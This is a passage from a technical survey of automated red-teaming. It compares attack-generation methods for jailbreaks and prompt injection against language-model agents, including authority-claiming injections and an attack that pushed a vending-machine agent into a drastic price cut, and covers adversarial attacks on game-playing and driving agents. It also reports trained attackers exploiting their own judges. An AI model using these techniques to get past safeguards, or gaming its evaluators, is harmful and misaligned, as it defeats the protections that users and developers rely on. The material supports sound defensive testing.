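2. Have the target write refusals to all the saved attacks, and fine-tune it on them.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting weights and empty its buffer of old attacks.

After the last round, they train a final attacker to imitate the attacks saved in all rounds.

Suppose β is 0.1 and an attack draws a reply that the classifier rates 90% likely to be toxic. The exponential factor is then e⁹, or about 8,100. Once the target reliably refuses, the factor falls to about 1. Changing the attack's capitalization restores the reward only if the target still fails on the new version, in which case the attacker has found a failure that the fine-tuning didn't fix. The method is therefore harder to exploit than a novelty reward.

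Yun and colleagues tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker on four targets of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each reinforcement learning method the same number of queries. They then fine-tuned each target to refuse 1,024 attacks from one method and measured how often it resisted attacks from the methods they compared.

| Source of the attacks used for fine-tuning | Average share of attacks resisted |
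|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.6% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
| Flow network | 91.0% |
| Flow network with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

On a target fine-tuned against the plain flow network, 31.28% of the new method's attacks worked, while only 0.07% of the plain flow network's attacks worked on a target fine-tuned against the new method. These rates come from different attackers facing different targets, though the paper's abstract describes them as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, which sounds like a before-and-after result. The extra fine-tuning added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a training run of about 22 and a half hours. The variety of attacks stopped increasing after five rounds.

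This method requires the ability to fine-tune the target or a close copy of it. Unlike a target curriculum, it also restarts an untrained attacker against a harder target in every round. Yun and colleagues had a graded toxicity score and fairly weak targets, so the attacker could recover after each restart. Against an agent that returns only success or failure, the new attacker might find no successes to learn from in the second round. A team could instead keep the attacker's weights between rounds and rely on the retrained target to push it toward different attacks, but it might keep returning to variations on its old one. Attacks from later rounds also need to be checked on the original target, because the attacker found them on a modified copy.

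### Counting techniques instead of wordings

Yun and colleagues noticed that embedding distance could be high even when most attacks fell into a few categories of harm. For example, several of the flow network's attacks asked in different ways where a particular person lives. The researchers therefore also measured how widely the attacks spread across a safety classifier's categories.

Damianakis and Psounis do something similar for prompt injection techniques. Their measure, coverage, is the share of techniques on a fixed list that an attacker has succeeded with at least once. The list is PIAtlas, a taxonomy they published earlier. It sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, such as by faking its source, applying social pressure or wrapping the request in fiction. The version they used has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

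Their attacker, AutoPI, needs no training. For each scenario, it tries a standard handwritten injection and then asks a language model to write one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. It revises each of these that fails up to three times, using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong. The search stops at the first success and makes at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts.

AutoPI takes its ideas from the same list that is used to measure coverage, so its coverage score could be circular. Damianakis and Psounis therefore gave no credit for the technique AutoPI had been told to use. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text three times without being given the attacker's identity, and a technique counted if at least two of the labels agreed. Of the successes from the sweep, 73% used the intended sub-technique.

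They compared this sweep with a version of AutoPI that only rewrites the handwritten injection, and with attackers trained in advance. The pre-trained attackers included the one from *Climbing the Hill* and PIMiner, which first builds a library of strategies. The target was Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques with a success, out of 34 | Average number of techniques among 98 successes |
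|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting only | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |

For the success rates, each attacker had at most as much computing time as the full sweep, including any training. The technique counts for the trained attackers come from longer runs. With exactly 529 attempts per scenario, rewriting broke 67.0% of scenarios and the sweep broke 42.9%. Rewriting found all 20 of its techniques within the first 100 attempts. The sweep had found 24 by then and kept finding more.

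The *Climbing the Hill* attacker broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep, but over 99% of its successful attacks involved claiming some kind of authority. A team would prefer that attacker for measuring how often the target fails. It would prefer the sweep for finding a varied set of failures to fix, partly because a defender trained on repetitive attacks may stay weak against other kinds.

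The sweep's lead shrinks from 31 techniques against 22 to about 23 against 20 when each attacker contributes the same number of successes. PIMiner matched or beat the sweep across all scenarios on embedding distance, which doesn't depend on the taxonomy, but the sweep led when Damianakis and Psounis excluded the scenarios that the handwritten injection had already broken. There is little evidence from Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust target. The sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios, no trained attacker broke more than 5, and the handwritten injection alone broke 4.

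Comparing methods at equal computing time also favors those whose attempts each take little computation. The sweep could make 529 attempts per scenario in the time the *Climbing the Hill* attacker took to make 41. The sweep's full run took about 305,000 queries. If the target sits behind a paid or rate-limited service, a team may be unable to make that many, and could sweep only the 34 techniques or a sample of the scenarios.

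### Exploring and exploiting

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) measures the same trade-off in a different unit, the number of distinct vulnerabilities found. Its system looks for failures across a whole agent, choosing what harm to aim for, how to present the injection and where to put it. They count each distinct combination of consequence, method and environment as one vulnerability if at least one test of it succeeds. Two language model "experts" propose the tests. The Explore expert looks for new consequences and places to attack, and the Exploit expert repeats, repairs and extends promising tests.

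| Experts used | Success rate of tests | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploiting alone had a slightly higher success rate than exploring alone but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. Combining them did best on both measures. However, each expert proposes up to eight tests per round, so the combined version may have run up to twice as many tests. That would explain some of its lead in vulnerabilities but not its higher success rate.

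The two measures can also rank defences differently. In tests of add-on defences, PI-Guard lowered the success rate more than MELON did on both benchmarks, but MELON removed 18 of the 96 vulnerabilities and PI-Guard only 12.

An attacker can also vary its methods but keep causing the same few kinds of harm. He et al. measured how evenly vulnerabilities were spread over categories by dividing the entropy of the categories' shares by its maximum, which gives 1 for an even spread and 0 if every vulnerability falls in one category. When Gemini-3.7-Flash and the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite wrote the attacks, their scores for methods were almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. For consequences, the larger model scored 0.90 and the smaller one 0.59. The methods scores alone would not have shown that the smaller model's attacks were less varied in the harm they caused.

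### Techniques missing from the list

Coverage depends on how attacks are categorized. ASPIRE's successful tests used six injection methods, while PIAtlas lists 34 techniques, so the same attacks could cover all of one list but only some of the other. A more serious problem is that coverage measured against any list leaves out techniques not on it. A labeller using PIAtlas would have to omit a new technique or file it under the nearest existing heading.

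Damianakis and Psounis accept that another taxonomy would give different numbers, and that coverage will change as researchers add techniques. They defend a fixed list because it lets people compare attackers on the same terms. They also argue that it is harder to game than a distance between texts, since changing capitals or adding an irrelevant question leaves the technique the same. AutoPI reads its taxonomy from a file, so users can extend or replace it, although Damianakis and Psounis have not yet run it with a different one.

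This is a good answer to the complaint that the categories are arbitrary, but it doesn't help with unknown techniques until someone discovers them. Even for listed techniques, AutoPI's failure to find a working attack is weak evidence that the target is safe, because three techniques that never worked for AutoPI worked for other attackers in the comparison. AutoPI also writes strings that look like the nonsense an optimizer can produce, but it doesn't run an optimizer to find ones that work. A learned attacker can find them, as AutoInject did with its repeated liturgical word.

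## Spending few attempts on one target

Cost or rate limits may leave a team with only 10 to 250 attempts at the system it wants to test, even if its attacker is already trained. The team then has to choose what the attacker does between attempts. It can ignore earlier results, revise its text, switch to another style, update its weights or consult notes from earlier work.

### Independent attempts or refinement

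An attacker can make each attempt independently of earlier results (best-of-N sampling) or read the result of each attempt before writing the next (sequential refinement).

Wallace and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal numbers of calls to the target, a model from the GPT-5 series. The attacker was an internal OpenAI model trained to be helpful without refusing, and its weights stayed fixed. In each test, a high-priority message gave the target an instruction, and the attacker filled a slot in a lower-priority message to try to make the target break that instruction. The refining attacker could call the target as a tool and see results such as the target's transcript, token probabilities and feedback from judge models. Both approaches improved with more calls, but refinement had a higher success rate at the same number of calls, and its lead grew as that number increased. The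 experiment does not show how much the transcript, the probabilities and the judges' feedback each contributed.

Training with the tool helps too. In OpenAI's replica of a public red-teaming contest, GPT-Red had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 at the same number of calls, and it also tended to make more calls.

Reading the results can save many attempts. In one search, GPT-Red had to find a secret four-digit PIN, and it used each answer to narrow down the possibilities. Guessing the 10,000 possible PINs one at a time would take about 5,000 attempts on average, while questions that each halve the remaining possibilities would take at most 14.

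Refinement did far worse in experiments by Hu and colleagues, who used an attacker with only 7 billion parameters and gave every method 120 attacks per harmful request. They tested two refinement methods, PAIR and TAP. In PAIR, the attacker revises its text after reading the target's reply and a judge's rating from 1 to 10. TAP explores several revisions as branches of a tree and drops the weak ones. Averaged over four targets and three attack setups, PAIR succeeded on 14% of requests and TAP on 15%, compared with 56% for independent attempts.

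Refining one idea can work less well than trying several. Suppose an attacker has 20 attempts and ten ideas, one of which works half the time while the others never work. If it picks an idea at random for each attempt, it succeeds at least once 64% of the time. If it picks one idea at random at the start and only polishes the wording, it succeeds about 10% of the time. If it drops each idea after two failures, it has enough attempts to try all ten and succeeds 75% of the time.

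Refinement is therefore worthwhile when the attacker can distinguish a bad idea from a badly worded one. OpenAI's attacker was probably better at this than a 7-billion-parameter model, and it also received more feedback. If a team doubts that its attacker can make this distinction, it can start several independent attacks and refine each one a few times.

An attacker can also refine its messages on a copy of the target. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red tested its messages in a simulation, then achieved all three of its objectives against the real agent, including a drastic price cut.

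### Learning which style suits the target

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler has a limited number of plays on several slot machines with unknown odds, and must divide them between testing machines and using the best one so far. In Red-Bandit, Ziakas and colleagues treat styles of attack as the machines. They trained ten adapters, small sets of added weights that each make the same model write in one style, such as slang or role play. Training used no queries to the target, because the attacker was rewarded when a guard model judged its prompts unsafe. During an attack, a bandit rule picks the adapter for each attempt and is rewarded when a guard model judges the target's reply unsafe.

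They tried two rules. The ε-greedy rule uses the style with the best record 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, in its standard form, picks the style with the highest value of

$$\bar x_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here nᵢ is the number of attempts with style i, x̄ᵢ is the share of those attempts that succeeded, and t is the total number of attempts across all styles. The second term is a bonus for styles with few attempts. Ziakas and colleagues set c to √2.

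Suppose a team has 30 harmful requests, one attempt at each, and three styles. After 24 attempts, the record might look like this.

| Style | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

UCB would use A next. If A failed twice in a row, its total would drop to 0.99 and UCB would switch to C, which has never worked but has had the fewest attempts.

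If the true success rates are 30%, 10% and 0%, and results match them exactly, UCB gives the three styles 14, 9 and 7 of the 30 attempts. This produces about five successes, compared with four from an even split and nine from using A every time. Thirty attempts are too few for the bandit to gain much, because it takes about 30 attempts with each style to separate a 30% success rate from a 10% one by two standard errors.

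A bandit with yes-or-no rewards doesn't help within a single scenario. Every style has zero successes until the first success ends the search, so UCB rotates through the styles. The bandit becomes useful when its record carries over between scenarios on the same target.

Red-Bandit's results fit this account. Against GPT-4o, the UCB version succeeded on 29.8% of requests with one attempt and 93.3% with ten. Atoxia, an attacker trained on a different model, succeeded on 48.2% and 82.4% with the same numbers of attempts. Ziakas and colleagues conclude that Red-Bandit leads when it has enough attempts to identify the best attack style, and warn that with few attempts it may never settle on that style. However, the Atoxia figures come from its own paper, and Atoxia did not adapt to GPT-4o's replies.

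The bandit also adds less when the attacker is already good. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with one attempt per request, it raised the untrained model's success rate from 38.5% to 50.9%. With the trained adapters, the rate rose only from 55.8% to 58.7%, or about three more requests out of 104.

Ziakas and colleagues suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose a target's weaknesses, but the two selection rules, ε-greedy and UCB, often make different choices. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, ε-greedy used uncommon dialects in 71% of its attempts, while UCB used them in 10% and favored historical settings. A few lucky early successes may be enough to lock ε-greedy into one choice.

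UCB has to try every option at least once, which is impossible with millions of options. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, faced this problem because they build each instruction to the attacker from one of 50,500 harmful requests and one of 13,311 tactics, which makes about 672 million combinations. They train a small neural network to predict which combinations will work, so that a success with one raises the predictions for similar ones. Before each attempt, the network scores 500 random combinations by drawing a number for each:

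$$\hat r\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad \sigma^2=\lambda\,g^{\top}U^{-1}g$$

The mean μ is the network's prediction, and g is the gradient of that prediction with respect to the network's weights. The matrix U sums ggᵀ over past choices, so σ is large for combinations unlike those already tried. The attacker gets the combination with the highest draw. This rule, called Thompson sampling, gives uncertain combinations a chance in proportion to how good they might be. For example, a combination with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2 gets a higher draw than one with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.05 about 31% of the time.

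With 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B, random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time. The bandit succeeded 15.5% of the time with λ at 1, which favours exploration, and 45.0% with λ at 0.01. But at 0.01 the bandit repeated requests more often than random selection did. Its 4,500 successes used 1,052 different requests, while the 876 random successes used 864.

Training took 10,000 attempts, far more than most teams can make on one target, but the trained network can guide short attacks on new requests. With its weights frozen, it chose tactics for 400 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with up to 150 attempts at each. It succeeded on 93.4% of them against Llama-3-70B, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier method. That comparison doesn't count the 10,000 training attempts on the same target, which add 25 attempts per request when spread over the 400 requests.

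### Updating the attacker during the attack

With Red-TTT, Hu and colleagues split the 120 attacks on each request into 15 rounds of eight and update an adapter on the attacker after each round. They start with a new adapter for each request.

A yes-or-no reward would be zero for whole rounds on a hard request, so Red-TTT uses a graded reward. Most of the reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply fulfils the request. The rest is a rating of how convincing and specific the reply is, plus a small bonus for longer replies that are not refusals. The rating counts less if the attack has drifted off topic.

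The update also differs from GRPO, because a single success is enough and the average attack doesn't matter. The advantage of attack i among n attacks is

$$A_i=\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}-\frac1n$$

and β rises from 1/3 in the first round to 5 in the last. Suppose the rewards in a round are 2, 1 and six zeros. In the first round, the advantages are about +0.08, +0.02 and −0.02, so the update favours both of the better attacks. In the last round, they are +0.87, −0.12 and −0.12, so only the best attack gains. This example leaves out replay, in which each update also includes the two best attacks from earlier rounds.

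Red-TTT broke 72.4% of requests on average, compared with 55.9% for a frozen attacker that wrote the same number of attacks. It led by 9 to 23 points in all 12 combinations of target and attack setup. It also broke between 23% and 69% of the requests on which the frozen attacker had failed 120 times.

The gains depend on the settings. On Llama-3-8B, the full Red-TTT method broke 66% of requests, while the frozen attacker broke 49%. Red-TTT broke only 50% with advantages like GRPO's, 46% without replay, and 46% with three rounds of 40 attacks. A team would first have to find good settings on another target, and the 120 queries don't include the ones needed for that.

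Some of the improvement may come simply from overcoming the starting model's refusals. In both cases that Hu and colleagues describe in detail, the attacker at first refused to write an attack. An attacker without refusal training, like OpenAI's, would not have this problem. But Red-TTT also added 12.5 to 23 points to Jailbreak-R1, which had already learned to attack through reinforcement learning, so overcoming refusals is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

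### Bringing a library of strategies

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, leave the attacker's weights alone and store what it learns as text. Their system, PIMiner, builds a library of strategy files for prompt injection and then makes at most ten attempts per scenario:

1. A language model called the router picks the three strategies that best fit the target and the scenario.
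2. The attacker writes an injection, reads the result and revises, for up to ten attempts. It also sees notes on earlier scenarios against the same target.
3. During training, a third model then groups the successful attacks by how they work. It adds them to existing files or starts new ones, and records where each strategy failed.

Training used at most 1,600 target queries, covering 20 scenarios from each of two benchmarks against four targets. Wang and colleagues compare the cost of these queries, about $20, with more than $100 for the 10,000 queries that reinforcement learning might need on a model like GPT-5. But the $20 excludes about $127 worth of calls to Claude Opus 4.7, which did the attacking, routing and sorting under a subscription.

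PIMiner broke GPT-5.1 in 61.9% of 21 test scenarios from IPIArena, a benchmark based on a public red-teaming contest, although it had not trained on that model. It broke Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its training targets, in 42.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8%. These figures are imprecise because there were so few scenarios. For example, the 42.9% is nine out of 21, which is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 63%.

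The best evidence for the library comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues removed both it and the notes on earlier scenarios, leaving an attacker that could only refine its own attempts. With the number of attempts unchanged, the average success rate on four new targets fell by 19.8 points when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attacks and by 17.8 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The library and the notes each helped without the other, so a team with a single scenario and no notes could still benefit from the library. Access to the library also raised the success rate of a different attacker, Gemini 2.5 Flash refining its attacks with PAIR, from 14% to 52% against GPT-4o-mini.

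PIMiner had mixed results against PISmith, which trained on each target first. On AgentDojo with ten attempts, PIMiner broke GPT-5-nano in 53% of scenarios and PISmith in 38%, but PISmith led on GPT-4.1-nano, 81% to 63%. Wang and colleagues took PISmith's figures from its own paper and tested PIMiner on only 30 scenarios, so small differences mean little.

Keeping notes from earlier tasks does not make up for a weaker attacker. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 carry lessons across ten data-theft tasks. The two did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones.

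### Matching the method to the feedback

The methods need different feedback, which may decide the choice before the budget does.

| Method | Feedback it uses during the attack | Attempts | Equal budgets in the main comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's query tool | Transcript, often with token probabilities and judges' feedback | Varied | Yes, in target calls |
| Red-Bandit | Safe-or-unsafe verdict on each reply | 10 or 20 per request | Yes against Atoxia, but with copied figures |
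| Adaptive Instruction Composition | Safe-or-unsafe verdict on each reply | 10,000 in all, then up to 150 per request | Yes against random combinations, no on HarmBench |
| Red-TTT | Graded score | 120 per request | Yes in attacks written, no in target runs |
| PIMiner | Final output and whether the attack worked | Up to 10 per scenario | Yes when removing its memory, no against PISmith |

With about ten attempts at one scenario, a library and a strong attacker that refines its text are the most promising choice. That many attempts would allow only one Red-TTT update. In the two cases that Hu and colleagues describe, the first success came after 32 failed attacks in one and 56 in the other. Retraining becomes realistic at around 100 attempts if the team has a graded score, which many injection tests don't provide.

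If 250 attempts have to cover many scenarios, a bandit algorithm can learn which attack styles work in the early scenarios and apply that to the rest. Ten styles would get only 25 attempts each on average, so a team would do better to start with the three or four that worked on similar targets. If there is only one scenario and each attempt returns only success or failure, it is hard to do better than varied independent attempts.

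### Tuning to the judge

Red-TTT's attacker could learn to exploit its judge, as the attackers trained on garak's detectors did. This might not show in the results, because the same classifier supplies most of the reward and decides whether an attack counts as a success. Hu and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, judge the same replies with the same instructions.

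| Target | Frozen attacker, original classifier | Frozen attacker, Gemini | Red-TTT, original classifier | Red-TTT, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 49.0% | 37.5% | 66.0% | 45.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.5% | 3.5% | 47.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.0% | 36.5% | 71.5% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% | 23.5% | 44.0% | 35.5% |

Under stricter judging, Red-TTT stayed ahead on every target, but its lead shrank from 17–22.5 points to 4–13. Hu and colleagues write that the stricter judging lowers the success rates but not the effect, though this is true only of the ranking.

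The frozen attacker's rates also fell, although it never trained on the classifier. With only one attempt per request, the two judges differed by at most two points on any target. This suggests that many of the classifier's errors arise when a method makes 120 attempts and keeps one that the classifier scores highly.

Zymet and colleagues trained with one judge and tested with another, which prevents the attacker from learning the second judge's errors. But their test allows up to 150 attempts and stops at the first one the second judge accepts. If that judge wrongly accepted 1% of failed attacks, independently each time, at least one of 150 failed attacks would be counted as a success 78% of the time. A third judge could check the accepted replies without querying the target again.

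A second judge is useful only if it measures whether attacks succeed. Ziakas and colleagues scored the GPT-4o comparison by keyword matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains no typical refusal words. They left out a GPT-4o judge's verdicts because, in their view, it often mistook successful attacks for failures. In their example, the request was for a plan to steal a car, and the reply explained how to gather and analyze data about car theft. GPT-4o labeled the reply safe, which seems right, while keyword matching would probably have counted it as a success.

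## Searching long episodes in games, control and driving

A game or a car journey consists of many small decisions, and a failure may come only at the end. An attacker that can interfere along the way has to choose when to act as well as what to do. Researchers often give it an interference budget, which limits how often or how strongly it can act within one episode. Without a limit, an attacker could make almost any agent fail, and a developer would learn little about that agent's weaknesses.

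The interference budget is separate from the query budget. A whole episode is one query, whether the attacker acts in it once or a hundred times. Learning to cause a crash with a single well-timed act can take many episodes.

### Learning when to act

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents that play Atari video games. Earlier attacks had slightly altered every image the agent saw. Lin and colleagues gave the attacker a switch b for each time step, set to 1 if it acts and 0 if it does not:

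$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\; R(s_1+b_1\delta_1,\dots,s_L+b_L\delta_L)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t\le\Gamma$$

Here s is what the agent observes at each of L steps, δ is a small change to it, R is the agent's expected score, and Γ is the interference budget. There are 2^L ways to set the switches, far too many to try. The attacker therefore follows a simple rule and acts only when the agent strongly prefers one action over another:

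$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s)\;\ge\;\beta$$

In Pong, the agent has little preference between moves while the ball is far away, but strongly favors one direction when the ball is about to pass its paddle. Across five games, attacking an average of 25% of steps lowered the score as much as attacking every step.

An agent's strong preference for one action does not always mean that a mistake would be dangerous, however. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that in a driving simulator the rule tended to trigger attacks on straight roads. The agent strongly preferred one action there because it was earning the most reward, but a mistake near a corner was more likely to cause a crash. The researchers tried two alternatives. One predicts where each possible mistake would lead a few steps later,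 and attacks if the predicted result is dangerous enough. The other trains an "antagonist", a second agent that decides at each step whether to attack and which mistake to cause. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the target's.

| Method | Steps needed in Pong | Steps needed in Breakout | Steps needed in the driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference rule | 6 | 5 | about 80 |
| Predicting the consequences | 2 | 2 | 1 |
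| Trained antagonist | 3 | 3 | not tested |

Prediction used the fewest steps, but someone had to write a formula for danger in each task. The antagonist needs no such formula, but it has to be trained. After 8 million frames of training on each of four simulated robots, it could do serious damage in one to five steps.

The interference budget makes that practice less productive. In *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025), an attacker may alter a simulated car's observations at most 4 times in an episode of up to 30 steps, and earns a reward only if it causes a collision. If an untrained attacker makes an alteration at each step with probability one half, the chance that it has any of its four left after 15 steps is under 2%, so it almost never interferes in the second half of an episode. If the car is vulnerable only then, the attacker faces a cold start, even if a well-timed alteration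 would work every time.

Fan and colleagues dealt with this by imitation. They trained a model on 250,000 examples from earlier attackers' successful episodes, then penalized a new attacker for departing from that model, with the penalty shrinking as the new attacker improved. Averaged over three driving agents and two traffic situations, imitation raised the collision rate from 64% to 72%. Most of the gain came from one agent's left turns, where the rate rose from 39% to about 80%. Training without imitation had given very uneven results there. When the same agent merged from a ramp, imitation lowered the rate from 65.5% to 56%, possibly because the imitated model was poor at merging. Each attacker trained for 512,000 steps, about 37 times as many as the car it was attacking.

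### How small a budget can be

For some machines, a calculation can show in advance that a budget is too small. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, trained an attacker that blocks control signals to a simulated machine, which then keeps repeating its last command. They proved that the number of blocked time steps N needed for a crash satisfies

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\ln G}$$

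V measures how far the machine is from balance. It starts at V₀, and the machine leaves its safe region when V reaches V_crit. Each blocked step multiplies V by at most G², so an attacker must block at least ln(V_crit/V₀) / (2 ln G) steps. For a simulated drone, G is 1.26 and ln(V_crit/V₀) is 2.21, which gives a minimum of 4.8, or five whole steps. An attacker limited to four steps should fail whatever strategy it uses, so its failure would not be evidence of a good controller. The trained attacker needed about 19 steps on average. The proof uses a simplified linear model, and the drone figure assumes an average starting state, so a few episodes could be exceptions.

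That attacker crashed every controller on all three machines in every episode. Simpler timing rules were less reliable. Blocking at regular intervals failed to crash one pendulum controller in 97% of episodes. A greedy rule, which blocks whenever the next step would take the machine further from balance, failed to crash one drone controller in 42% of episodes. It did as well as the trained attacker on the pendulum, but it skips useful blocks that do no immediate damage.

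*ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, still includes attacks with fixed timing, which alter every nth frame. Such a test takes little compute, but Haroon and colleagues' results suggest that it can make an agent look more robust than it is. The damage also depends on the size of the attack budget. In a small worked example, *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) shows the damage growing with the budget and then levelling off, so a result at one budget is a poor guide to results at others.

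### Estimating how often rare failures happen

An attacker that finds a crash does not show how often the agent crashes in ordinary use. Ordinary testing measures that rate very slowly if the car crashes only once in, say, 100 million miles. Importance sampling takes fewer tests because the tester deliberately picks situations where failure is likely and then corrects for having done so. The estimated failure rate is

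$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,C_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where x is the situation in a test and C is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it did not. The weight w divides p, the probability of that situation in ordinary use, by q, the probability that the tester picks it.

Suppose one drive in a thousand includes a dangerous merge, and the car crashes in 10% of those drives and in no others. The true rate is 1 crash in 10,000 drives. A tester who runs 1,000 ordinary drives has a 90% chance of seeing no crash at all. If the tester instead includes a dangerous merge in half of the 1,000 drives, about 50 end in a crash. The tester gives each crash a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. The same precision would take more than 500,000 ordinary drives.

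The same tester can also give a wrong estimate with no sign of the error in its standard error. Suppose the car has an unsuspected fault that causes a crash in one of every 10,000 drives without a merge, which doubles the true crash rate. The 500 drives without a merge have a 95% chance of missing this fault. If they miss it, the estimate and its standard error are the same as before, and the tester reports half the true rate. If the fault causes one crash, that crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to ten times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but a team usually makes only one. If the tester picks only dangerous merges, repeating the test will never reveal the fault.

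### Predicting failures from weaker versions

To pick dangerous situations, a tester has to know where the agent is likely to fail, but an agent that rarely fails provides few failures to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) had this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated humanoid that was supposed to stay standing. After about 300,000 episodes of training, it fell once in 110,000 episodes. It had fallen far more often earlier in training, so they used the records from those earlier episodes to train a failure predictor, a network that estimates the chance of a fall from the starting pose and the stage of training.

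They illustrate the reasoning with an idealized case in which the chance of failure is a product:

$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here g is the difficulty of the starting situation x, and h is the weakness of the agent version θ. If an early version fails a thousand times as often as the final one, testing it identifies the difficult situations a thousand times as fast. The predictor can be badly wrong about how often the final agent fails and still be useful, as long as it ranks the situations correctly.

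To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew a batch of ordinary starting situations, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling with q(x) proportional to p(x)√f(x), where p(x) is how often a situation normally occurs and f(x) is its predicted risk. This minimizes the estimate's variance when the predictor is accurate. If two situations are equally common but one is 100 times as risky, it is sampled only 10 times as often.

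| Goal | Episodes, ordinary testing | Episodes, with the predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Estimation saves less because it has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first. Time also falls by a smaller factor than the number of episodes. Finding a fall took 77 hours with ordinary testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

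The predictor also helped choose between agents. In ordinary testing of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell, so the results gave no way to rank those 36. Testing with the predictor identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one ordinary testing would have selected.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that with few samples their method can often underestimate the risk. They suggest running ordinary tests alongside it, and using the ordinary estimate if those tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. But the safeguard doesn't help when failures are too rare for ordinary tests to find, which is when a team most needs the predictor.

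### Virtual drivers that learn from dangerous moments

Uesato and colleagues chose only how each episode began. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), the attacker controls the traffic around the car under test. The other cars mostly behave as in real traffic, but learn when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and which one.

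Testers can alter only a few decisions per drive if the correction is to work, because the weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights of all its altered decisions. Suppose a nearby car cuts in with probability 0.001 at a given moment in real traffic, and the tester raises this to 0.5. Each time the car does not cut in, the weight is multiplied by 0.999/0.5, or about 2. After 20 such moments, the drive has a weight of about a million, and one crash at the end of it would dominate the estimate. Unaltered decisions have a factor of 1, so changing only a few keeps the weights manageable. Even so, Liu and Feng (2024) write in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex traffic, and that many testing methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

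Training the virtual drivers is difficult too, because nearly every moment of a drive is safe. Those moments contain almost no information about how to cause a crash, but they add random noise to each training update. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng, Liu and others removed them and trained only on safety-critical moments, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. Liu and Feng give the theory behind it. If safe moments contribute nothing to the update on average, removing them leaves the expected update unchanged and makes it less noisy:

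$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}}\;\ge\;10^{\,r}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the update, and one moment in 10^r is critical. If one moment in a million is critical, using every moment makes the variance at least a million times as large as using only the critical ones. The inequality also assumes that the size of a moment's contribution is independent of whether it is critical, which Liu and Feng consider roughly true early in training. The method depends on a rule for recognizing critical moments. If the rule misses some kind of danger, the virtual drivers will not learn to create it.

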